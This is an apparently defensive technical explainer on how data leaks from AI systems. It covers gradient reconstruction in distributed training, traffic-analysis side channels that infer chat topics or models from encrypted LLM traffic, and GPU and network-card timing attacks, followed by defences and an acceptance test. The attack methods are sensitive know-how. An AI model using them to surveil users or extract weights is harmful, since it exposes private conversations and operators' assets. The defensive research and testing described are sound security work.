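A gradient can reveal the data that produced it, and in the simplest case the calculation is exact. Suppose one layer of a model computes y = Wx + b from an input x, and let δ be the gradient of the error with respect to y. The gradients that the worker sends are then

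$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\delta x^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\delta .$$

In a fully connected layer, each row of the weight gradient is the layer's input multiplied by one number from the bias gradient. An attacker who reads both gradients can therefore recover the input by dividing a row by its number. For example, if the row is (1, 2, −1.5) and the number is 0.5, the input is (2, 4, −3).

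This works for a single example. With two examples, the row contains the average of δ₁x₁ and δ₂x₂, so division gives only a mixture of the two inputs. The attacker can still guess a set of inputs, compute their gradient, and adjust the guess until its gradient matches the real one. As the number of examples grows, more guesses fit almost equally well. Rounding the gradient to fewer digits has a similar effect. The attacker also needs the current weights to compute a gradient.

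Another leak comes from the table in which a language model keeps one row of numbers for each token. A training step changes only the rows of tokens that occurred in the data, unless the model also uses the table to produce its output. An attacker who reads the table's gradient can therefore list those tokens, though not their order. The list can reveal a name or a diagnosis when a step uses only a few short messages, but reveals little among millions of tokens, where nearly every common word occurs.

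Averaging over a cluster hides much of this, but a worker may receive some data before it is fully mixed. In the ring method, each worker divides its gradient into as many parts as there are workers and begins by sending one part, unmixed, to its neighbour. The neighbour receives the other parts already added to other workers' contributions. The unmixed share is a thousandth of the gradient in a ring of 1,000 workers and an eighth in a ring of eight.

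Large training runs have most of the conditions that make reconstructing training data from gradients fail: many examples per worker, rounded numbers and hundreds of workers. An attacker inside a worker can get the data more easily from the data loader, which reads it from storage in plain form. Reconstruction is a greater risk when several hospitals or companies train a model together and share only gradients so that nobody else sees their records. Their datasets are often small, and every participant needs the current weights to take part.

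## What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides the contents of a message, but anyone on the route can still see when each packet passes, which way it travels and how large it is. Drawing conclusions from these measurements is called *traffic analysis*. Researchers have used it to identify the topic of a conversation with a language model, the model itself, and the task that a team of AI agents is working on. These experiments all recorded traffic between a model and its users or agents, not encrypted traffic between the machines of a cluster.

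### Why size and timing stay visible

Web services encrypt their traffic with a standard called TLS. Its modern ciphers scramble data without hiding its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, describe the relation as

$$\text{size(encrypted)}=\text{size(original)}+C,$$

where *C* is a small constant. The service can hide the length by adding filler, at some cost in bandwidth, but TLS doesn't do this on its own.

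Chat services leak more than most websites because they stream each token, or small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready. An eavesdropper can see a long series of sizes and times instead of a single total size.

*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of a single encrypted packet can reveal how many tokens it holds and how many characters they contain. In traffic recorded from DeepSeek's programming interface, packet sizes were close to multiples of 266 bytes, so a packet of 804 bytes probably held three tokens. About 264 bytes per token were fixed data, so the three tokens had 804 − 3 × 264 = 12 characters in total.

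A service that sends its whole answer at once still leaks information through timing. Most of the delay comes from producing tokens one after another, so an observer can use it to estimate the number of tokens, as *Time Will Tell* (2024) explains. In one of its examples, a model classifies a text as positive or negative and explains why. The explanations for the two labels tend to differ in length, so the delay can reveal the label.

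### How an attacker trains a classifier

The attacker, an ordinary customer of the same service, sends it many prompts on known topics and records the encrypted replies. Each recording becomes a row of numbers, such as packet sizes of 112, 115 and 108 bytes with gaps of 40, 1 and 38 milliseconds, with a label such as "medical". A learning program then looks for patterns in the numbers that predict the label. Once it works, the attacker runs it on a recording of somebody else's conversation to predict its topic.

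A fair test uses prompts that were absent from the training data, because a classifier can otherwise score well by recognising the answers to particular prompts. A classifier trained on ten topics also assigns one of those ten to every conversation, even one about an eleventh topic. Researchers call a test *closed-world* if it includes only topics the classifier was trained on, and scores on such tests are usually higher than an attacker could expect in practice.

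### The token-length attack of 2024

The first well-known attack on chat services used only the lengths of tokens. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) acted as an eavesdropper who records a user's traffic and tries to rebuild the assistant's answer. A very large number of answers can fit the same lengths. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so even "She has a ____ and a _____" can be completed grammatically in almost 800,000 ways.

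The researchers therefore trained a language model to translate lengths into sentences, using several hundred thousand GPT-4 answers. The model learned the stock phrases that assistants often open with. A second model guessed each later sentence using the previous guess as context, since a sentence about applying a cream probably follows another about the cream.

In a test on 10,000 GPT-4 answers, the attack succeeded on 53% of first segments, which are roughly first sentences, and reconstructed 27% very closely. It succeeded on 38% of whole answers. On recorded traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft services, the success rate ranged from 18% to 53%, and was lowest where OpenAI's interface sent tokens in pairs. On topics that the training data didn't cover, the success rate fell from 53% to 28%.

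"Success" here means a similarity score above 0.5, a threshold that Weiss and colleagues chose after asking 100 people whether reconstructed sentences captured the original topic. In one reconstruction that passed with a score of 0.53, certain foods help with "weight loss and inflammation" rather than the original's "mental focus and productivity". An eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about food, but would be wrong about the reason. Several providers have since started adding random filler to streamed tokens or sending the tokens in larger groups.

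### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could detect one sensitive topic without reconstructing any text. The eavesdropper could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. They chose the legality of money laundering as the topic and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They tested the classifier on 20 versions that were not in its training data.

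Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of target conversations that raise an alarm. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50% on this data. The best classifier for each model scored from 71.2% (a small Amazon model) to almost 100% (Mistral's large model). According to the paper's text, 17 models scored above 98%, but its detailed results list only 13 at 98% or more.

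Packet sizes accounted for most of the leak. One type of classifier averaged 97.1% with sizes alone and 71.8% with timing alone. Sending tokens in larger groups only partly reduced the leak. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 83.5% against it.

All the recordings were made before OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, so the scores no longer describe those services. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. The researchers tested only single questions, and a longer conversation might leak more.

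### Why a rare topic causes false alarms

A classifier that does very well in a test can still be nearly useless for surveillance if the target conversations are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of target conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a test where half the conversations are about the target topic, 95% of its alarms are correct. If there are 10,000 other conversations for each target, it raises about 500 false alarms for every correct one.

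In general, with 10,000 other conversations per target, a recall of *r* and a false-alarm rate of *f*,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r}{r+10{,}000\,f}.$$

An attacker can reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but this lowers recall. The table assumes the classifier still catches 20% of the targets.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 10,000 other conversations | Share of alarms that are correct |
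|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 500 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 95% |

To address this problem, McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to the same ratio of 10,000 to one, and reported 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 of the 28 models. But a few thousand conversations are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1 in 50,000. At 50% recall, the projected precision for several models drops straight from 100% to 10.5%. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test questions would produce this drop, so the test set was probably about that size.

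A classifier that makes no mistakes in 2,340 trials could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 1 in 780, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, it would raise about 13 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, and only 1.5% of its alarms would be correct. The classifiers may be much better, but the experiment was too small to tell. The researchers advise reading the projection conservatively.

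An attacker can identify people more reliably by watching them for longer. But false alarms probably recur for the same person, since a bank employee who often asks about financial rules would set off the same mistake repeatedly. Two false alarms in a row are therefore probably more common than the one in a million expected if they were independent and each occurred once in 1,000 conversations. Even a poor alarm can be useful to a government that only wants a list of people to investigate further, and its mistakes then harm the people it wrongly suspects.

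### NetEcho

NetEcho describes an attack meant to recover both the user's prompt and the model's answer. The attacker watches the victim's encrypted traffic, knows which model the application uses and has an account with that application. The attack combines measurements of how many tokens arrive together and how many characters they contain.

1. *Sort by topic.* A classifier assigns the recording to one of ten medical or legal topics.
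2. *Look up similar conversations.* The attacker has already recorded thousands of their own, and picks those whose traffic resembles the victim's most closely.
3. *Write an answer that fits.* A language model on the attacker's machine writes a similar answer, but may use only tokens whose lengths match the recording.
4. *Guess the prompt.* A second model proposes prompts that could have led to this answer.
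5. *Compare.* The attacker sends these prompts to the real application, keeps those whose traffic matches best, and repeats the process up to three times.

The first step worked well on all six applications tested. Using both measurements, the classifier chose the right topic in 73% to 98% of medical conversations and 81% to 93% of legal ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Some of these applications got their answers from a provider that grouped tokens or added filler, but these protections helped little when the application's own web page then passed the text to the user token by token. An operator can therefore lose a provider's protection without noticing.

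The results for full recovery are harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues report success in 95% of cases on average, but they count an average similarity of 50% as success. In the medical test, the similar conversations from step 2 already averaged more than 50% before the attack generated any text, because the prompts were structured lists of symptoms and any two looked alike.

Character-by-character similarity is a stricter measure, on which identical texts score 1. Depending on the application, it rose from 0.42 in the looked-up conversations to between 0.49 and 0.94 for legal answers, and from 0.32 to between 0.33 and 0.85 for medical answers. The attack recovered much of the wording in some applications and almost nothing beyond the looked-up examples in others. Similarity rose less for legal prompts than for legal answers, from 0.31 to at most 0.47, because the traffic constrains the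 answer directly and the prompt only through its meaning.

The attack needed only about $55 in fees and 150 hours of GPU time for 1,200 conversations. But the victims' conversations came from the same two datasets as the attacker's examples. A user who asks a general assistant about any topic would be a much harder target.

### The 2026 benchmark and teams of agents

The earlier studies used different data and attackers, so their scores are hard to compare. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 conversations the same way, running each of 60 prompts 100 times on each of ten open models. Their attacker sees only the time, size and direction of packets.

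The classifier identified the right model in 95.7% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. It was less accurate at identifying the kind of prompt, such as summarising or writing code. Using only the model's replies, it was right in 67.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing, and it often confused code with mathematics.

The benchmark also covers teams of two to five agents working together on tasks such as fixing bugs, analysing contracts or bargaining. The attacker saw the traffic between the agents and their model, but not the messages that agents sent one another. In teams where every agent could contact every other, the classifier correctly identified which of ten types of task the team was doing in 85.3% of cases. In teams with a central planner, accuracy was 86.0%. When the attacker watched only one agent, accuracy was 66.5% and 78.0% respectively.

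Hiding packet sizes would not fully protect such a team. When the researchers removed everything related to size, the classifier still reached 54.0% and 58.7% accuracy from the timing of calls and pauses. For example, a team that fixes bugs waits for test runs between calls, while a team that bargains mostly exchanges text. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on one way of organising a team and tested on the other, so it did learn some habits specific to one arrangement.

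The abstract gives higher scores than these (97.7% for models, 76.7% for prompts and up to 90.7% for agents), but they don't appear in the detailed results. The tests were also closed-world and used small models on the researchers' own server, without the noise of a real internet connection. The scores are therefore closer to an attacker's best case than to what an attacker should expect in practice.

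### Recognising a model or a serving technique

To an attacker looking for a software flaw, the topic of a conversation matters less than which model produced it. Models differ in speed, how they split text into tokens and how they phrase answers, and these differences affect the traffic. In the benchmark, the classifier could distinguish two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base because further training had changed how one of them answered.

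The most useful features were *bursts*, runs of packets in one direction. A classifier using only these scored 94.2%. The size of the smallest burst was nearly constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suspect that this size comes from fixed records the server adds to the text. Many interfaces repeat the model's name in every message, so part of the fingerprint may be the length of that name. If so, an operator could remove that part by renaming the model, and the classifier's score would overstate how much it recognises about the model's behaviour.

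The fingerprint's accuracy also depends on the settings. It fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when the researchers added instructions around each prompt, and from 98.5% to 92.2% when they used 20 candidate models instead of five.

A serving technique can also leave a pattern in the traffic. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token and continues from there. Predictable text therefore arrives in larger groups of tokens than less predictable text.

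Suppose the small model drafts *k* tokens and the large model accepts each with probability α. The second token counts only if the first was also accepted, and so on, and the large model always adds one token of its own. The average number of tokens per check is

$$1+\alpha+\alpha^2+\dots+\alpha^k .$$

With four drafted tokens, each check yields 3.4 tokens for easy text (α = 0.8) and 1.6 for difficult text (α = 0.4). If a check takes 50 milliseconds, the user receives about 67 tokens per second for easy text and 33 for difficult text. An eavesdropper can easily measure this difference.

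Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, tested five techniques that speed up language models but make the timing of replies depend on their content. They sent two prompts 100 times each, recorded the timing of the replies, and could then identify which of the two a victim had sent with almost 100% success. They limited every reply to 150 tokens so that its length could not identify the prompt. On open-source systems, they also recognised the topic of a conversation with more than 90% precision. Results on ChatGPT and Claude were weaker, but they could still distinguish certain messages or identify the user's language.

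The number of tokens per packet can also reveal that an operator uses a technique for generating several tokens at once. In NetEcho's recordings of DeepSeek's interface, most packets held one to three tokens, which fits DeepSeek's published method of predicting several tokens at once. In GPT-4o's interface, 98% of packets held exactly two tokens, but the recordings gave no clear sign of the technique behind them. *Speedbumps* (2026) also treats the accept-or-reject steps of speculative decoding as a source of observable side channels.

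### How far this narrows the search for a flaw

None of these studies tried to identify the serving software or its version, so the idea that an attacker could find a software flaw from traffic patterns is an inference they did not test.

Detecting speculative decoding in encrypted traffic does little to identify the server software, because vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM all offer it. But an attacker does learn that this optional feature is switched on, and can then concentrate on its code, which fewer people use and test than the core of the server.

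Knowing the model may help an attacker somewhat more, because developers of open models often publish recommended start commands for a particular server, and many operators probably copy them. An attacker who recognises the model can look up the command and guess the rest of the setup, though the operator may have configured it differently.

The fixed data around each token could in principle reveal which version of the server software is running. If a new release adds a field to every message, each packet grows by the same number of bytes. An attacker could install several releases of an open-source server and compare their packets with the victim's. They would need separate recordings for different hardware and settings, since both affect the timing. Fifteen releases on three types of GPU with four common configurations make 180 combinations, and a proxy in front of the server can also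 change the packets.

Encrypted traffic can at best shorten the list of programs a system might be running, whereas a readable version string identifies the software in a single message. The shorter list is most useful to an attacker who wants to find an unknown flaw and has to choose which program to study. An attacker who already has an exploit for vLLM may just try it, unless a failed attempt would alert the operator.

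### Estimating a model's size from training traffic

Inside a cluster, somebody who controls a network switch can measure encrypted traffic in the same way, and the volumes are large and regular. With the ring method, the volume that each of *N* workers sends per training step depends directly on the size of the gradient. For a gradient of *P* numbers with *b* bytes each, it is

$$V=\frac{2(N-1)}{N}\,P\,b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P=\frac{N}{2(N-1)}\cdot\frac{V}{b}.$$

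Suppose an observer sees eight workers send 24.5 GB each per step. With eight workers, each sends 14/8, or 1.75, times the size of the gradient, so the gradient is 24.5/1.75 = 14 GB. At two bytes per number, the model has 7 billion parameters. The number of workers has little effect on the estimate: with 1,000 workers, the same volume per worker would mean 6.1 billion parameters.

The observer's other assumptions matter much more. The same 24.5 GB could come from models of very different sizes:

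| What the cluster actually does | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Plain ring with two bytes per number | 7 billion |
| Four bytes per number | 3.5 billion |
| Two bytes, with weights spread over all workers (*sharding*) | 4.7 billion |
| Gradients compressed to one byte | 14 billion |
| Two bytes, but the observer mistakes two steps for one | 3.5 billion |

With full sharding, no worker keeps a complete copy of the model. The workers therefore collect the weights twice per step as well as averaging the gradients, which makes three transfers of (*N* − 1)/*N* instead of two. Observers are likely to misjudge the length of a step because training programs overlap transfers with computation. The programs send the gradients of the last layers while still calculating those of earlier ones, so there may be no clear pause between steps.

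Estimates of model size based on traffic have the largest errors for the largest models. If each worker handles only a sixteenth of the model, a gradient of 7 billion numbers comes from a model with 112 billion parameters. Some traffic may also never reach the switch, because GPUs in the same server usually exchange data over direct links. An observer who knows how the operator arranged the training could correct for both effects, but may well know the model's size already.

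The size of a cache transfer between prefill and decode workers can similarly suggest the length of a user's prompt. If a model has 80 layers and stores two arrays of 1,024 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, its cache takes 2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, so an encrypted transfer of 328 MB suggests a prompt of about 1,000 tokens. The estimate is too low if the decode worker already held part of the cache. The traffic studies have not tested this calculation or the training example on a real cluster. A model's size or a prompt's length could interest a rival or a spy, but neither reveals a flaw in the software.

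### Side channels in network cards and GPU links

Researchers have measured leaks in a cluster's hardware more directly. In these experiments, the attacker shares a device with the victim and measures how their own requests speed up or slow down, rather than observing packets. Encrypting the network traffic doesn't prevent this.

*Pythia* (Tsai, Payer and Zhang, 2019) describes a timing attack on RDMA network cards. These cards keep information about recently used memory regions in a small cache, so requests to those regions are slightly faster. The attacker fills the cache with other entries, waits, and then times a request to the region of interest. A fast response means that a victim on another machine has used the region since the cache was filled. The attack took 57 microseconds and was right 97% of the time. The attacker needs their own RDMA connection to the server that the victim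 is using. A neighbouring tenant would have one only if both shared a storage service or the provider had separated customers badly. The attack reveals which data the victim used but not its contents.

*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta et al., 2023) describes an attack on a server with several GPUs connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. The attacker's program ran on one GPU and timed its access to another GPU's cache. It could use the delays to identify which application the victim was running and to estimate the number of neurons in one layer of a small neural network. The attacker needs permission to run programs on the same server and to reach the victim's GPU over NVLink.

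*NVBleed* (2025) used the load on NVLink and performance counters that ordinary users could read. Its classifier distinguished 18 scientific and machine-learning applications with F1 scores of up to 0.98. The leak also worked between virtual machines on Google's cloud, where the researchers used it to tell which 3D character a victim was rendering. An attacker there has to rent GPUs in the same physical server as the victim, which is impossible if each customer gets whole servers.

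## Protecting cluster traffic and testing the protection

An attacker on one machine in a cluster learns far more from an open job interface or a readable prompt than from packet sizes. Operators should therefore shut down unneeded services first and address leaks through packet size and timing last. This order also saves work, because a service that is no longer running needs no firewall rule, certificate or encryption.

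### Removing services and dividing the network

The operator first lists the programs that accept connections on each machine and finds out who uses them. A Ray dashboard that nobody opens, an optional SGLang service left over from a test, and the SSH server inside a container image are likely candidates for removal. If only programs on the same machine use a service, it can listen on the local address alone. The operator has to build the list from the running machines because one vLLM component ignored this address setting.

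The firewall should then *deny by default*, rejecting every connection that no rule allows, so that any newly installed service starts out unreachable. Writing rules for a cluster already in use is hard because a missing rule can stop a training job. Operators can begin by having the firewall log the connections it would reject without blocking them, for long enough to include a checkpoint and a restart.

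Dividing the network limits what one break-in exposes. An attacker on one machine in an undivided cluster of 1,000 can try to connect to the other 999, but only to 99 if the cluster is split into ten separate groups of 100. Machines that train a model together have to stay in one group, so the boundaries usually run between jobs and between functions such as the gateway, serving, training, storage and switch management.

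*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes much further. It is a draft standard for AI companies that expect attacks from the most capable states. Under the draft, the whole network has no connection to the outside, and machines with direct access to the weights are in a further enclosure inside it. Only tested and signed programs may run on those machines, so researchers can't run code interactively there. Experiments that nobody has fully reviewed run elsewhere, in confined virtual machines.

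The draft also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the enclosure. If a model has 500 billion weights of two bytes each (8 × 10¹² bits) and the outgoing line carries one million bits per second, copying the weights would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The same line can carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes per token, so the model stays useful. The limit slows the theft of weights even if nobody notices it, but it does little to protect prompts and answers, which are small. It could also make training across several sites infeasible, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question.

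### Checking every caller

A firewall rule usually checks only the address a connection comes from, so it lets through an attacker on a permitted machine. The services therefore need to check who is calling. With *mutual TLS*, which Ray offers as an option, both sides use certificates to prove who they are before they exchange data. The service also has to limit what each caller may do, which Ray did not do.

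Each service should have its own identity. If services share a token, the operator has to replace it on every machine that uses it after a break-in on any one of them. With separate keys, the operator can cancel only the key of the affected service. The operator can also limit what each key allows, so an inference worker's key might let it report on its cache but not submit jobs.

Some services, including PyTorch's distributed features, can't check who is connecting to them. The operator can put them behind an encrypted network connection that accepts only known machines, though this doesn't separate two programs on the same machine. Thiergart and colleagues want GPUs to identify each other directly, using keys built into the hardware. According to the US government controls that their draft extends, checking devices on a large scale is difficult, and organisations may limit the checks to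 some devices. An ordinary operator would do best to start with job schedulers, weight storage and management interfaces.

### Where to encrypt

Encryption can happen in several places, which differ in who holds the keys and therefore in who can still read the data.

| Place | What it hides | Who holds the keys | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application (TLS) | Message contents | Each program | Small for short messages, large if it replaces RDMA |
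| Network layer (IPsec) | Contents and port numbers | The operating system or the network card | Depends on which of the two encrypts |
| Network card | Everything the card encrypts before sending | The card | Lower than on a processor |
| GPU interconnect | Data passing between GPUs in one server | The GPUs | 10% to 18% of bandwidth |

None of these hides the timing or volume of traffic. If a program or network card does the encryption, an administrator of either machine can also read the data, because it is unencrypted in ordinary memory.

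TLS suits scheduling commands, metrics and passwords because they are small. It suits RDMA poorly because TLS runs in software, and RDMA gets its speed by bypassing software. On a 40 Gbit/s card, *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* measured 37.2 Gbit/s with RDMA and 21.6 Gbit/s with TCP, the protocol beneath TLS. The delay was 0.74 microseconds with RDMA and 8.95 with TCP. Neither test used encryption, so the 42% loss of throughput comes from giving up RDMA and excludes any slowdown from encryption.

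A program could instead encrypt the data on the processor and then send it by RDMA. In *RoCE BALBOA*, a server processor reached about 3.6 GB per second this way, partly because the method of starting the encryption was slow. At that rate, the averaging step for a model with 8 billion weights, in which each worker sends almost 32 GB, would take nearly nine seconds, compared with 0.64 seconds on an unencrypted 400 Gbit/s link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) puts the limit for a single core of a newer processor at 13.9 GB per second, so four cores could in theory keep up with the link. But the data would have to pass through the processor's memory. Many clusters avoid this with GPUDirect RDMA, which *The Life of a Token* describes as letting the network card read GPU memory directly.

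The network card is the best place to encrypt large transfers, since every packet passes through it. *RoCE BALBOA* found encryption on the card faster than on the processor. Cards can use IPsec for RoCE v2 but not for native InfiniBand, which doesn't use IP packets. Encrypting in the network switch is a weaker option because it leaves traffic on the cable between machine and switch readable, and in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* the switch became the bottleneck at higher rates.

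NVIDIA's newer GPUs can encrypt their NVLink connections inside a server. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced bandwidth by 11% to 18% for direct copies between B200 GPUs. They report a loss of about 10% for averaging gradients, but the speeds they list, 185 GB per second without encryption and 156 with it, differ by 16%. Small writes slowed down more, from 3.7 microseconds to 14.5.

### Confidential computing

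*Confidential computing* is meant to protect a customer from the company that owns the machines, which encrypted links don't do. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with keys that the host doesn't have, the GPU blocks the host's access to GPU memory, and both encrypt the data they exchange. Before handing over any data, the customer checks an *attestation*, a record of the loaded software that the hardware signs.

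Asad and Grunseid compared the same server, models and disks with the protection on and off. A well-configured inference server lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, while unmodified software lost 30% to 40%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13%. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, report losses of 13% to 27% for inference on the newer B300.

Both studies find the same cause. The GPU itself calculates as fast as before (99.8% of normal speed for matrix multiplication on the B300), but communication between processor and GPU becomes slower. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, every command that the processor sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. When vLLM ran a 9-billion-parameter model, it sent about 185 commands for each step of writing text, so the expected delay was

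$$185\times 12\ \mu\text{s}\approx 2.2\ \text{ms}.$$

The measured step grew by almost exactly that much, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording a whole sequence of commands and submitting it once. In an artificial test, this reduced the time per step from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times.

Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the performance loss in one test by switching off a vLLM option that normally saves time. The option prepares the next step while results are still being copied, but under confidential computing the copies no longer overlap with other work. An operator who turns on confidential computing and keeps the usual settings may therefore lose far more performance than necessary.

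Both pairs of researchers work for companies in the confidential-computing business. Yin and Wang ran most tests only once, and say their results are good evidence of large effects but not of small differences. Neither study measured RDMA between servers, so the 1% to 3% figure is weak evidence about a model spread over many machines.

Some physical attacks still work, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that vendors exclude such attacks from their promises. In October 2025, university researchers published one called TEE.fail, in which a cheap device between a processor and its memory modules recorded enough encrypted traffic to recover the keys that sign attestations. Somebody with those keys can make an unprotected machine look protected. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Blackwell GPUs depend on the processor's protection to isolate memory and verify code, so the GPU doesn't offer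 an independent defence.

Yin and Wang found that the attestation also doesn't cover the program that manages the switches between GPUs, or the routes set in those switches. The host controls both. The attestation can't show that the attested software is free of flaws, either. If an inference server loads pickled data from untrusted sources, an attacker can run code inside the protected area and reach the weights and prompts.

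### Logs and error messages

Triton's error message shows why services should not reveal internal details to callers. A service can send the caller a general error with a random reference number and keep the full report in a log, where engineers can find it by that number. It can also leave its name and version out of greetings and replies.

Logs also need protection because they can contain prompts, file paths and tokens, and in many companies more people can read them than can log in to the servers. Programs should remove passwords before writing an entry, because deleting them later misses any copies already made. Hiding version numbers only slows an attacker down, so the software still needs updating.

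### Padding, batching and delay

*Padding* adds meaningless bytes so that messages of different lengths look alike. If a service pads every record to 64 bytes, a 20-byte record grows by a factor of 64/20 = 3.2, and an observer can't distinguish it from a 50-byte one. The relative increase is smaller when records already contain a lot of fixed data. DeepSeek's interface sent about 264 bytes around each token, so a four-character token made a record of about 268 bytes. Padding that record to 320 bytes adds only 19%. Padding a 16 GB gradient to a multiple of 64 bytes barely increases its size, but doesn't hide anything useful.

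Several chat services add a random amount of padding instead. This hides single tokens better than long answers, because the random amounts average out. Suppose each token gets between 0 and 31 extra bytes, with every amount equally likely. The standard deviation is about 9.2 bytes. Over an answer of 400 tokens, the observer's uncertainty about the average token length is only

$$\frac{9.2}{\sqrt{400}}\approx 0.46\ \text{bytes}.$$

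McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against their classifier for conversations about money laundering. Their summary uses a model that was unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bytes for each token |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

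Other models benefited more. Fake packets lowered the size-based score from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini but did not help Gemini 1.5 Flash. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. McDonald and Bar Or judge that random padding probably makes the attack impractical for now. This is plausible because a small rise in false alarms matters a great deal when the target topic is rare, but a better classifier could make the attack practical.

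*Delay* hides timing. If a model generates 67 tokens per second for easy text and 33 for difficult text, a service can send 33 per second in both cases, but users wait twice as long for easy answers. Grouping tokens also causes delay. At 50 tokens per second, the first token in a group of five waits 80 milliseconds for the others. Sending the whole answer at once removes the sequence of packets, but at that speed a user would wait ten seconds for 500 tokens, and the total size would still be visible.

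Defences against only one kind of leak give little protection. Pouryousef and colleagues found that their classifier identified models just as well when it ignored either packet sizes or timing. When it ignored bursts, its accuracy fell from 95.7% to 86.3%. Changing the *temperature*, a setting for how varied the answers are, lowered the accuracy from 93.2% to between 75.0% and 88.8%. But the classifier had learned from traffic at one temperature, and an attacker could record traffic at several.

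Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of building a chat application and found complete defences in only one. Most companies that build on someone else's model can't add padding, because it requires changing how the service streams its answers. Cluster operators should protect the connection between the gateway and users first, because strangers can observe it and the published attacks apply to it.

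### An acceptance test

The operator can test these measures by simulating an attacker who controls one ordinary machine. The tester has administrator rights on that machine but no special access elsewhere, and works on a system with no real customer data.

1. *Record the traffic.* The recording should cover normal work, a checkpoint, a software update and a restart, because programs often send names, versions and passwords only when they start. For RDMA, the tester also needs a copy of the traffic from the network card or switch.
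2. *Count the readable flows.* A flow is all the traffic between two programs. The tester sends a request with an unusual random phrase and searches the recording for it, both as text and as token numbers. Finding it proves that a flow is readable. Not finding it doesn't prove encryption, because compression can also hide a phrase, so the tester checks each protocol as well.
3. *List the services that answer without credentials.* The tester tries to connect to every address and port and makes a harmless request, such as asking for the status. A second round uses valid credentials that belong to a different service, which should also fail.
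4. *Try to tell versions and workloads apart.* A colleague runs two software versions, or two kinds of job, in random order. The tester trains a classifier on labelled recordings and then identifies new ones without labels.

The test results should state what each readable flow contains, because the number of readable flows alone can mislead. If 1,190 of 1,200 flows are encrypted but the other ten carry scheduling commands, an attacker may still be able to read every prompt. The test fails if any unexpected service accepts jobs or changes without credentials, regardless of the other results.

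The tester needs enough trials for the last step. Someone guessing between two versions gets at least 15 of 20 right only about 2% of the time, so 15 correct answers are good evidence of a leak. But 10 correct answers don't rule out a leak, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% would sometimes do that badly. With 200 correct answers out of 400, the true accuracy is probably between 45% and 55%.

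Even then, the result holds only for this classifier and these recordings. An attacker with a better method, a longer recording or control of a switch could see more, and a change to one firewall rule can invalidate the result the next day. The test also doesn't cover flaws in programs that accept data from approved callers. A cluster could pass every step while a malicious package reads the weights from memory.

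### RAND's five security levels

Companies can mean very different things when they say they protect their weights well. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed a common scale in RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. The scale describes each level by the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources for one attack |
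|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

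The acceptance test covers only a small part of any level, because an attacker can also bribe an employee or tamper with hardware before delivery. The budgets may also need revising, because they date from before AI agents could find flaws and write exploits cheaply. An attacker with $10,000 can probably do more now than in 2024.

Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended levels on RAND's scale for models with certain dangerous capabilities, but it does not claim that the company has reached them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to research methods, which are harder to protect than weights because a person can pass them on in a short conversation. RAND also says that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels, but this is a guess that no audit supports.

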